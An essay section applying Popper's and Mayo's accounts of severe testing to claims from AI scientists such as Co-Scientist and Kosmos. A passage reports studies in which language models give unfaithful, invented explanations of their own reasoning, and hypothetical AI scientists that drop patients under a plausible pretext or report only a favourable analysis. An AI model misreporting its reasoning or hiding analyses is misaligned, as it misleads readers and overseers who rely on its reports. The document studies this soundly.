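An example helps show whether "hard to vary" can cope with such fluent explanations. Suppose the AI scientist explains the gene result by saying that the variant changes the shape of a receptor, a protein on the cell surface that the drug binds to, which makes the drug bind more tightly and work better in carriers.

If the trial had come out the other way, with 40 of 100 carriers and 56 of 100 non-carriers improving, the explanation could still have included the variant, the changed shape and the tighter binding. It would only have needed to add that cells withdraw receptors that a drug occupies for too long, which does happen with some drugs. Tighter binding would then have explained why the drug worked worse in carriers. If the trial had found no difference, one could have said that the two effects cancelled out. Because this explanation could have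 been made to fit any result, the actual result gives no reason to believe it.

A more specific version is harder to reverse. For simple binding, the share of receptors that the drug occupies is

share occupied = C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. Tighter binding means a smaller K. Suppose that the usual dose makes C equal to K in non-carriers, so that the drug occupies 50% of their receptors. If it binds three times as tightly in carriers, K is a third as large and the share is 75%. Tripling the concentration in non-carriers would also give 75%, so they should then respond about as often as carriers do on the usual dose.

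To reverse this version, one would again have to claim that occupying more receptors makes the drug work worse. But then a higher dose should also work worse in non-carriers. If earlier trials had shown that higher doses work better, the reversed explanation would contradict them.

The criterion still holds, but it depends on more than the wording of the explanation. A language model can write "three times as tightly" as easily as "more tightly", and the number constrains nothing until someone measures the binding. In the example, the earlier dose trials ruled out the reversal. Deutsch would probably agree, since he holds that the best explanations are the ones that existing knowledge constrains most, and that passing stringent tests makes an explanation better. Judging whether an explanation is hard to vary therefore relies on earlier test results, as does judging a source by its track record.

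Trying to reverse an explanation is still useful because a pharmacologist could do it in a few minutes and drop many weak proposals before anyone books a laboratory. But rejecting every claim that lacks a good explanation would be a mistake. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and their patients were right to take it.

Eulig proposes a similar check that uses data. Someone turns the AI's explanation into a prediction about which group will score higher under conditions the AI did not use to support its claim, then runs the simulation under those conditions. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations Eulig had identified across 28 runs. The other three, from the agents that measured the first quarter of each event, were found only by recalculating with a measure already known to work, and no such measure would be available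 for a real discovery. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, and because Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, they may catch a smaller share of new mistakes.

### When the stated reasoning did not produce the claim

An AI scientist may also explain how it arrived at a claim. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that readers find plausible from those that are faithful to the process behind a decision. In an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted into a model's written reasoning a reason to leave out an expected answer, and later asked the model why it had left the answer out. In one example, the question was about the twentieth century, and Einstein appeared in about 99% of answers without the insertion. One sample explanation for leaving him out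 was that he did most of his work before the twentieth century. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that, without such interference, changed its arguments between two opposite questions so that it could answer no to both.

People also invent reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices, though those reasons had not influenced what they chose. Mo replies in *Position: The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) that scientists, unlike AI systems, have a reputation to protect.

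The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that it often does not matter how an AI system reached its result. He relied on an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist Kekulé said he found the structure of benzene in a dream, and nobody rejects the structure for that reason. If an opaque neural network suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify it independently, the opacity does not weaken the justification. In knot theory, for example, neural networks found patterns that suggested new conjectures, and mathematicians then proved theorems.

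Duede's argument is sound, but the justification has to be independent. An AI scientist that both analyses the data and writes the report supplies part of the justification itself. Suppose it leaves out twelve patients because the result looks better without them, and gives a respectable medical reason. Readers who trust that reason will misjudge the evidence. They need either a new analysis by someone else or the complete record of what the system did, which Mo wants research software to save automatically.

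The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a different worry in *Nature* in 2024, that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding. Scientists may believe they understand a subject better than they do, or that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit the tools. They could then produce more science but understand less. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a similar effect, "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", in anyone who reads a fluent answer.

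Independent justification does not remove this danger, because it may support only part of what readers come to believe. A good trial could show that carriers respond better to the drug, and a doctor could reasonably prescribe it to them on that basis. But the same trial would provide almost no evidence that tighter binding is the reason, since many other mechanisms would produce the same difference. A company that read the AI's explanation alongside the successful result might still spend years developing a drug that binds even more tightly.

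## Popper's account: surviving attempts at refutation

A good track record and a good explanation both turned out to depend on earlier tests, so it matters what makes a test good. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He started from the logical point that no number of white swans can prove the claim that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes that claim. Popper concluded that scientists propose general theories as conjectures and try to refute them, rather than establishing them by collecting favourable cases. In his account, experiments matter because they are attempts at refutation.

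### What a theory rules out

A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Popper complained that the psychological theories of Freud and Adler were so flexible that their followers saw confirmations everywhere. But falsifiability was not his whole criterion. As Mayo (2018) notes in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, Popper accepted that astrology is falsifiable. He considered it unscientific to cling to a theory after its predictions had failed. He also counted a deviation from a theory as a refutation only if it was reproducible, since a single odd result might be a fluke.

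Some theories rule out more than others. In Popper's terms, a theory has more empirical content if it covers more cases and makes more precise predictions about them. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) adapts an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, comparing two weather forecasts for Turin. One forecast is that it will rain on three days next month, and the other is that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast fits 4,060 of them, and the second fits only one.

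These are counts of patterns, and the chance of success also depends on the climate. Suppose every day in Turin has a 10% chance of rain, independently of the others. A month then has exactly three wet days about 24% of the time, so a forecaster who predicts three wet days could easily be right without any theory of the weather. A forecaster who also names the three days would be right by chance about once in 17,000 months.

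### Why corroboration is not a probability

Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived severe tests. In *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, Sprenger (2015) quotes Popper's description of corroboration as "an evaluating report of past performance". This report covers how testable the theory is, how severe its tests were, and how it performed in them.

Popper did not treat a high degree of corroboration as a high probability of truth, because a claim generally becomes less probable as it says more. Adding detail to a proposed mechanism has this effect. Similarly, a forecast that names which three days will be wet cannot be more probable than a forecast of three wet days. Someone who only wanted to be right could predict that it will rain at some point next year. Popper thought science aims at informative claims that have stood up to experience, and wrote,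 "Science does not aim, primarily, at high probabilities".

Popper even argued that universal theories, which cover an unlimited number of cases, have a probability of zero. If so, no evidence could make them probable, since prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the Bayes factor. Few Bayesians would accept a prior of zero for all such theories, but the argument about content does not depend on it.

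### A measure of severity

Popper later proposed a formula for how severe a test is:

severity = [p(e|h,b) − p(e|b)] / [p(e|h,b) + p(e|b)]

Here h is the hypothesis, e is the result, and b is the background knowledge, or what people take for granted during the test. p(e|h,b) is the probability of the result given the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and p(e|b) is its probability given the background knowledge alone. The measure is 0 when the hypothesis makes no difference to how probable the result is. It approaches 1 when the result would be extremely improbable without the hypothesis.

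Suppose a hypothesis gives a result a probability of 0.95. If the background knowledge alone gives it only 0.05, the severity is 0.90/1.00, or 0.90. If the background knowledge already gives it 0.80, the severity is 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. The hypothesis predicted the result equally well in both cases, but in the second case the result was already likely without the hypothesis.

Popper also used the plain ratio of the two probabilities, the version Rubin (2025) cites in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. This ratio ranks tests in the same order, and here it gives 19 and about 1.2.

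The formula favours bold conjectures. The probability p(e|b) includes the case where the hypothesis is true, so it is at least p(h|b) multiplied by p(e|h,b). If p(h|b) is 0.5, no experiment can make the ratio of p(e|h,b) to p(e|b) exceed 2 or the severity exceed 1/3.

Popper had less success in measuring corroboration. His formula was the severity formula with one term subtracted from the denominator, the probability that the hypothesis and the result are both true. That probability is the prior probability of the hypothesis multiplied by p(e|h,b). With the values 0.95 and 0.05 again, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 scores about 0.91, and one with a prior probability of 0.05 scores about 0.94. The more probable hypothesis therefore scores higher on the same evidence, which is the opposite of what Popper wanted. Sprenger proves that no measure based on the same probabilities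 can reward both successful prediction and testability while meeting a few other plausible conditions. The idea of corroboration may survive this result, but there is little reason to expect that a single score can measure it.

### Whose background knowledge?

Nobody recorded a value of p(e|b), the probability of the evidence given background knowledge, for the experiments with Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system. Applying Popper's account to its claims therefore requires judging from the published literature how surprising each success was.

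A success can support a claim about nature, for example that a drug kills leukaemia cells, or a claim about Co-Scientist, for example that it can discover things specialists don't know. For the claim about the drug, the relevant background knowledge is what specialists already knew. For the claim about Co-Scientist, it also includes anything in the model's training data or that its web searches could find, because the system can repeat an answer from these sources without being able to discover anything.

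### The leukaemia drugs

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests of single drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia. In the first, oncologists picked five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, partly because earlier laboratory work suggested that these five might help. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

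The most potent drug was binimetinib, which is approved for melanoma. But doctors had already given it to leukaemia patients in a published clinical trial, where it had limited success on its own, so its effect on cells in a dish was not very surprising. The cell experiments did not test Co-Scientist's newer suggestion, which was to use the drug earlier, in patients who had not yet had other treatment.

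The second round was harder because the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had proposed for this leukaemia and that had no laboratory evidence for treating it. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Scientists studying this leukaemia had already investigated the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with this drug, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel.

Whether one success out of three is surprising depends on how often other drugs would succeed. To take two made-up rates, if 1 in 5 comparable drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, at least one of three would do so 49% of the time; if only 1 in 50 did, this would happen 6% of the time. Testing some randomly chosen drugs alongside Co-Scientist's would have given an estimate of the actual rate.

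The table gives the KIRA6 result as the concentration that produced half the maximum effect in each type of cell, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |

KIRA6 was 18 times as potent in KG-1a cells as in the comparison cells, but less potent in HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells than in the comparison cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. That is a reasonable conjecture, but if it arose from these results, it cannot also get credit for predicting them. Predicting which other cell lines will respond, before anyone tests them, would be a much more severe test. A ranked list of cell lines would be easier to refute than the claim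 that KIRA6 will reduce survival in some leukaemia cells.

### The liver fibrosis targets

The fibrosis experiment had a very small comparison group. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to liver fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue in the liver. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in such changes: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. One of the scientists chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reviewing the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five targets in tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells.

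Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, HDACs and BRD4, reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Neither of the scientist's two targets worked. This favors Co-Scientist, but five targets are very few. If exactly two of the five worked, a random pick of three would include both 30% of the time.

Published work also already contained much of the answer. *Targeting Mechanotransduction at the Transcriptional Level*, a 2016 paper, named BRD4 as a target for reversing liver fibrosis. *BRD4*, a 2024 review, reports that JQ1, one of the BRD4 drugs in the experiment, had prevented and reversed the condition in mice. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that vorinostat, their HDAC drug, had reduced fibrosis in rodents, though they describe the earlier evidence as very limited.

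Still, earlier results in animals did not guarantee success in human tissue. Drugs against EZH2, one of the scientist's failed targets, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The successes were therefore somewhat surprising and gave the two targets some corroboration. They are weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can find targets a careful reader of the literature would miss.

### The gene-transfer hypothesis

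In the third experiment, researchers tried to keep the answer from the system. The question concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel inside shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage normally needs a matching tail to inject its DNA into a bacterium, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in very different species.

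José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues found that cf-PICIs make their own shells and attach them to tails from various phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) quotes Costa as calling it "a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken the team several years.

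The final answer was secret, but many of the clues had been published. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, a 2019 paper, reported that the wider family of PICIs could move between different genera of bacteria. *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, a 2022 review, noted that PICIs use several kinds of phage as helpers. The team's own 2023 paper, which was among the material given to Co-Scientist, described cf-PICIs taking phage tails. The researchers then thought the tails had to come from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop this assumption, which had held the researchers back and which Co-Scientist may simply have missed. Penadés has said that all the pieces had been published separately.

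The severity of this test depends on how much the clues narrowed the possible answers. If they left four equally plausible answers, so that p(e|b) was 0.25, a system certain to find the right one would pass with a severity of 0.60. If they made the right answer 80% likely, the severity would be only 0.11. Both probabilities are guesses, and this was one question, chosen by people who knew the answer. Combining scattered clues is still valuable, and specialists with access to the same papers had taken years to reach the conclusion.

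The laboratory experiments corroborated the hypothesis about how cf-PICIs spread, and the system's agreement with them did not test it further. Co-Scientist's other suggestions may provide a better test of the system itself. According to the blog post *ay ay ay ai*, Penadés said that the system offered four more hypotheses, all of which made sense, and that his group was working on one that the researchers had never thought of. If experiments support that one, nobody can say that the system was led to an answer the researchers already had.

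### Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction

Failed predictions are ambiguous too, as successful ones are. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis rarely predicts anything without auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the materials and much else. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

When the DNMT1 drug failed to reduce scarring, for example, defenders of the target could have blamed the result, perhaps correctly, on the drug's toxicity or on the liver tissues' lack of immune cells, which play a part in real liver disease.

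Scientists can be right to hesitate before accepting a result that contradicts an established belief. In the 1960s, kuru, a fatal brain disease, was widespread among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists then believed that every infectious agent contains DNA or RNA. Stanley Prusiner later found protein but neither DNA nor RNA in his preparations of the agent behind a related disease, and at first thought he had made a mistake. Mayo notes that it is still logically possible that some DNA or RNA is involved. But the result kept recurring, and defending the old belief would have stopped researchers from learning more about these diseases.

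Popper knew that logic alone could not settle such cases, so he added rules of method. Scientists may change an auxiliary assumption to save a hypothesis only if the change makes the whole set more testable. For example, they may blame the missing immune cells if they also predict that a DNMT1 drug will work in tissue that contains them. This rule is especially useful with AI scientists, which can produce a plausible excuse for any failure within seconds. A laboratory could require a new prediction with each excuse and drop the hypothesis if that prediction also fails.

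### Sincere tests and unreported analyses

Popper held that a result corroborates a hypothesis only if it comes from a "genuine or sincere" attempt at refutation. As Rubin explains, a test counts as sincere if the result was improbable given the background knowledge, with a probability well below ½, and if an accepted rival theory predicted something different. Sincerity in this sense is not a state of mind, so a machine's test can meet this requirement. The eclipse observations of 1919 are a standard example of a sincere test, because Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different amounts of bending in starlight. In the KIRA6 experiment, there was no such rival theory predicting that the drug would fail.

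An AI system can meet both conditions without having any intentions. But Popper admitted that sincerity cannot be fully formalised, and he relied on other scientists to judge it. He did not expect them to be unbiased, only to be eager to criticise each other's favourite theories. That protection weakens if the critics share the author's biases. Co-Scientist's agents debate and rank one another's hypotheses, but in the published experiments they all ran on Gemini 2.0 models. Criticism from a different model, or from a rival laboratory, would be closer to what Popper had in mind. (An AI system named POPPER goes further and designs tests of hypotheses itself.)

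Rubin argues that severity in Popper's sense does not depend on preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. Popper's formula contains only the result, the hypothesis and the background knowledge, so it makes no difference why a researcher chose a particular analysis or when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Many researchers, by contrast, defend preregistration as a way to show how severe a test was.

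Suppose an AI scientist tests three genes that have no effect, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, and reports only the one that appears to have an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Rubin argues that the published claim concerns one gene, so the relevant rate is still 5%. Mayo thinks Popper's measure fails because it ignores how researchers obtained and selected the result.

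Rubin is right about the formula, but critics can judge only what they see. Someone who does not know about the other two genes may find the reported effect more impressive than it is. Popper's demand for reproducible effects gives some protection, because a spurious effect will usually disappear when someone tests the same gene in new patients. Until then, a reader of a single report has little defence against an AI scientist that tried many analyses and reported only one.

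### Why rely on a corroborated claim?

The most serious objection to Popper's account is that people who rely on a claim need it to hold in future cases, and corroboration doesn't show that it will. Popper rejected induction, the inference from past cases to future ones, and described corroboration as a report on past performance. But a doctor who prescribes a drug because it passed every trial is assuming that those results are evidence of how it will affect the next patient.

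Popper answered that corroboration guides a choice between competing theories. If people must act, they have "no more rational procedure" than to prefer the theory that has best survived serious criticism. This works reasonably well for a laboratory deciding what to study next. After the fibrosis experiment, it made sense to pursue HDACs and BRD4 before DNMT1, and a wrong choice would have wasted some time and money. Popper's answer is much less satisfying for the doctor, who can also decide not to prescribe the drug and needs some reason to expect it to work.

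Mayo (2006) objects that calling the procedure rational does not show that it helps anyone reach the truth. She argues that Popperians must first show that severe methods of testing exist. If a method would usually expose a false claim, passing it would give the doctor a reason to accept the claim, which a record of past success alone does not.

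## The error-statistical account: how often the test would have caught the error

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, uses statistics to measure how well a test can expose false claims. This approach is called error statistics because it relies on error probabilities, which measure how often a test would lead to a given mistake if someone repeated it.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim:

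1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agrees with it less well.

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) give the example of a student who scores very high on a hard exam. If students who don't know the material almost never score that high, the score is good evidence that this student knows it. If everyone got full marks on the exam, the same score would fit that claim just as well but wouldn't be evidence for it. A school that trusts scores on the hard exam will also rarely be wrong in the long run, but Mayo and Spanos are mainly interested in what the score shows about this student.

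Popper's formula depends on how improbable the result was given the background knowledge. Mayo also considers results that could have occurred but did not, because they show what the test could have detected. Severity therefore depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

### The temperature of the water

In Mayo's main example, a water plant has had an accident. Engineers want to know whether the water it discharges now averages more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which could threaten the ecosystem. They take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The average is 152 degrees.

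If the true mean were 150, the average would have been lower than 152 about 98% of the time. If the true mean were below 150, a lower average would have been even more likely. The claim that the mean is above 150 therefore passes with a severity of about 0.98. For any other temperature m, the calculation is

severity of "the mean is above m" = probability of an average of 152 or less if the mean is m

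The table gives the results, along with those for an observed average of 153.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity if the average is 152 | Severity if the average is 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

An average of 152 gives the engineers good evidence that the water is warmer than 150 degrees but poor evidence that it is warmer than 153. If the mean were 153, they would have seen a higher average 84% of the time. An ordinary significance test with a cut-off at 152 would reject the null hypothesis in both columns.

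Mayo recommends that researchers also report at least one claim that their data do not warrant. A convenient choice is the claim that the true value exceeds the observed one, which always has a severity of 0.5 in this kind of test. In the imaginary gene trial, the improvement rate was 16 percentage points higher among carriers than non-carriers, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the researchers fixed the analysis in advance, the claim that carriers respond more often has a severity of about 0.99. The claim that the difference exceeds 10 points has a severity of about 0.81, and the claim that it exceeds 20 points has a severity of about 0.28. An AI scientist could easily print three such severities beside every effect it reports.

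Large samples are often misread, and Mayo and Spanos use severity to show that, for the same p-value, a larger sample indicates a smaller excess. Suppose the engineers' average is two standard errors above 150, so that the p-value is about 0.02. With 25 measurements, the average is 154, and the claim "above 151" has a severity of 0.93. With 400 measurements, the average is only 151, and the severity of the same claim falls to 0.50. In a dataset of millions of cells, even a negligible difference can produce a very small p-value.

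### What a negative result rules out

Now suppose the average is 151, which is below the cut-off. The engineers have not found a significant excess, but they cannot conclude that the mean is at most 150. If the mean were just above 150, they would have seen an average higher than 151 only about 16% of the time, so the claim "at most 150" has a severity of 0.16. The severity is 0.84 for "at most 152" and 0.98 for "at most 153", so the engineers can rule out a large excess but not a small one.

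Statisticians often judge a negative result by the test's power, which they calculate from the cut-off before seeing any data. Mayo and Spanos replace the cut-off with the actual result. Averages of 149 and 151.9 would both be negative results here, and the test's power is the same for both. But the claim that the mean is at most 151 has a severity of 0.98 if the average is 149 and only 0.18 if it is 151.9.

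### An audit of three Kosmos hypotheses

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses about radiation that the AI scientist Kosmos had proposed. They reconstructed each analysis and compared the result with what randomly chosen genes would give. The second hypothesis concerned two genes, OGT and CDO1, which have separate rows in the table.

| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well | Verdict |
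|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA repair genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT activity predicts the response of a group of genes that radiation turns down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not significant |
| CDO1 activity predicts the response of a group of genes that radiation turns up | The same 16 lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
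| The activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index of 0.613; hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7%; 37.4% | Uncertain |

Random genes are a useful comparison because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. If random genes predict an outcome as well as the ones Kosmos named, there is little reason to single out Kosmos's genes. Nusrat and Nusrat say their method applies Popper's principle of falsification. Mayo's conditions also apply to the audit, because "refuted" and "well supported" are claims that need evidence.

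### A refutation from four cell lines

For the first hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat ranked four cell lines by the activity of five DNA repair genes before radiation, and again by how much radiation increased the activity of nine genes that p53 controls. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Four lines can come in 24 orders, and 18 of these give a correlation of at least 0.4 in size. Two of the 24 give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08. An ordinary two-sided rank test on these four lines therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the result would have missed the threshold even if the hypothesis were correct, missing it is no evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

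The negative sign does carry some information. If Kosmos meant that lines with more active repair genes respond more strongly, the data point slightly the other way. By a rough calculation, a true correlation of 0.7 would have given a result above −0.4 about nine times in ten, so the result is some evidence against a link that strong. The chance would be about three in four with a true correlation of 0.3 and 15 in 24 with no link at all, so the test could hardly distinguish a weak link from none.

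"Unsupported" would therefore have been a better verdict than "refuted". Mayo and Spanos point out that a claim and its denial can both lack severe support. A test with 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.5 would need about 30 cell lines.

### A success in the data that suggested it

CDO1 looks much better. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes correlated with the response as strongly as CDO1 did. But human cells have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and at that rate about 78 of them would correlate as strongly. If Kosmos searched them all for strong correlations, it was bound to find some like this one, even if none of them would appear in other cells.

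The severity of the claim therefore depends on how many genes Kosmos searched. Suppose that CDO1 has no more connection with the response than a random gene. If Kosmos chose it from the literature before looking at the correlations, a result this strong would occur only about 0.4% of the time. If Kosmos instead picked the best of 10 such genes, the chance of a result this strong would be about 4%, rising to about 32% for 100 genes and about 98% for 1,000. These figures treat the genes as independent, which they are not, but the trend would be similar.

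Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that published work on metabolism and stress may have guided Kosmos to CDO1, which would have narrowed the search. On the other hand, Mitchener and colleagues describe runs of up to 12 hours in which Kosmos repeatedly analyses data, searches the literature and generates hypotheses. Someone would have to count the comparisons in the run's code to find out which case applies. The audit's p-value of 0.0039 is correct as an error probability only if Kosmos had settled on CDO1 in advance. (Bayesians dispute whether the number of comparisons should affect the evidence at all.)

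The audit could not settle the matter because it used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos. If the correlation was a coincidence in those lines, recalculating it would reproduce the coincidence. The audit could detect other errors, such as a faulty calculation or a correlation no stronger than those of random genes, and OGT failed it. It was a reasonably severe test for those errors but almost no test for a chance pattern in the data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent datasets or experiments would be better.

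A new set of 16 cell lines would be a far more severe test if the researchers fixed the group of responding genes beforehand. If CDO1 had no link to the response, a positive correlation of 0.70 or more would appear in only about 1 in 800 experiments. If the true correlation were 0.70, the new lines would give a significant result almost 90% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would also be informative.

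### The prostate cancer signature

The third hypothesis shows why the choice of null hypothesis matters. An ordinary test of whether the 12-gene score was related to the cancer's return gave a p-value of 0.007. But Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the score largely reflects how fast tumour cells multiply, as many other sets of genes do. If so, an ordinary test would often give a positive result for arbitrary genes. This makes it a poor test of whether these 12 are special, and the comparison with random sets of genes is a better one.

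The two measures in that comparison gave different results. The concordance index is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Only 1.7% of random sets matched Kosmos's index of 0.613. The hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk rises with each unit of the score, was unremarkable.

The concordance index is probably the better guide here. A score that barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per unit and still predict little, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe putting the scores on a common scale. Their verdict of "uncertain" is still reasonable, because Kosmos had analysed the same patients' data.

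### Many ways for a claim to be false

Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, objects that "if the claim were false" does not specify a single probability. Take the claim that a coin always lands heads. Any toss could refute it, so it is as falsifiable as a claim can be. But the claim is false of a coin that lands heads 99.99% of the time, and that coin would still land heads on all of 100 tosses 99% of the time. However many tosses there are, some coin that can land tails would probably land heads every time. Dale concludes that, on a strict reading of Mayo's definition, nobody can severely test the claim. He proposes measuring how many of the possible outcomes a hypothesis rules out, without using probabilities.

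Mayo answers a similar complaint by considering only the alternatives that deny the claim within a statistical model. Researchers then calculate severity for the value that is hardest to distinguish from the claim, as the engineers did at the boundary of 151 degrees. For the coin, 100 heads in a row can support only a weaker claim than "always heads". If the coin landed heads 97% of the time, 100 tosses would all land heads in only about 5% of attempts, so "more than 97% heads" passes with a severity of 0.95.

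Mayo's reply works when a model lists the possible values. For a claim such as "the drug works better in carriers because it binds more tightly", there is no complete list of rival mechanisms. Researchers can still name particular rivals and judge whether their experiment would have exposed each one. Mayo and Spanos allow such qualitative judgements, but these don't give a number, and a rival that nobody thought of remains untested.

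Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers object instead that, in the water example, "above 153" would have a severity of 0.16 even if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although an average of 152 would then be astonishing. Mayo replies that such an average would count decisively against 100, and might make the engineers suspect a broken thermometer, but would not be evidence for more than 153. A white swan likewise refutes the claim that all swans are black without showing that 90% of them are white. Mayo is right, because ruling out one bad hypothesis can leave many better hypotheses that nobody has compared with the favoured one.

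### Is severity a probability in disguise?

In simple cases, severity has the same value as a Bayesian posterior probability. Someone who considered every water temperature equally plausible before measuring, and then measured an average of 152, would assign a probability of 0.84 to "above 151". Severity is therefore easily mistaken for the probability that the claim is true.

Mayo accepts that a claim's probability and its severity can be equal in special cases but denies that they mean the same thing. The two numbers also differ when there is relevant prior information. Suppose past records suggested a mean of about 150 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Combining those records with the new average would give "above 151" a probability of 0.50, while its severity in the new test would still be 0.84.

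A claim can also be very probable but badly tested. An AI scientist might "confirm" that smoking causes lung cancer by collecting only papers that agree. The claim is true, but the search would have supported it just as well if it were false. Mayo's distinction is useful for judging a piece of research, but it does not give a doctor the probability that a drug works. Bayesians argue that this probability must also depend on what proportion of such claims are true.

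### Severity in larger samples

Glymour raises a mathematical difficulty in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*. As a sample grows, the power of an ordinary test to detect a given effect approaches 1, but severity does not always converge. Suppose the true mean is exactly 151, so the claim that it is above 151 is false, and the engineers accept any claim with a severity of at least 0.95. They will accept this false claim 5% of the time, whether they take 100 measurements or a million.

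This happens because severity compares the observed average with the averages expected if the mean were 151. Here the mean is 151, so severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Glymour shows that the error disappears in large samples only if the engineers also raise their threshold towards 1. How fast they must raise it depends on the alternative, and no single schedule works uniformly for all alternatives.

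Mayo notes that p-values have the same property, which keeps the false-positive rate at the level the researchers chose. The difficulty also arises only at the boundary. If the true mean is 150.8, the engineers will wrongly accept "above 151" about 3% of the time with 100 measurements, but only about once in 7,500 attempts with 10,000.

But the boundary matters a great deal for an AI scientist that screens genes, because a gene with no effect lies exactly on the boundary of the claim that it has a positive effect. Of 20,000 such genes, about 1,000 would pass at a severity of 0.95, no matter how much data the system had on each. If the system instead had to show that an effect exceeded some useful minimum size, more data would remove nearly all of these false claims.

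### Assumptions behind the error probabilities

Every severity calculation relies on a model of how the data arose. The water example assumes that the 100 measurements are independent. Suppose instead that each pair had a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the engineers took many of them on the same hot afternoon. The standard error would then be about 2.4 degrees instead of 1, and the severity of "above 150" would fall from 0.98 to about 0.79. Results from different cell lines may not be independent either, since lines from the same type of tumour tend to resemble each other.

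Mayo calls a result only an "indication" until researchers have checked the assumptions and looked for selection effects. The statistician Christian Hennig broadly accepts severe testing but doubts that such checks can do everything Mayo needs. In his contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), he argues that the checks should themselves be severe, but their severity is usually hard to calculate. Some irregular forms of dependence cannot be detected from the data. Hennig expects the unsolvable problems to affect any rival approach too, so he sees them as a reason to be cautious about exact severity values rather than to abandon severe testing.

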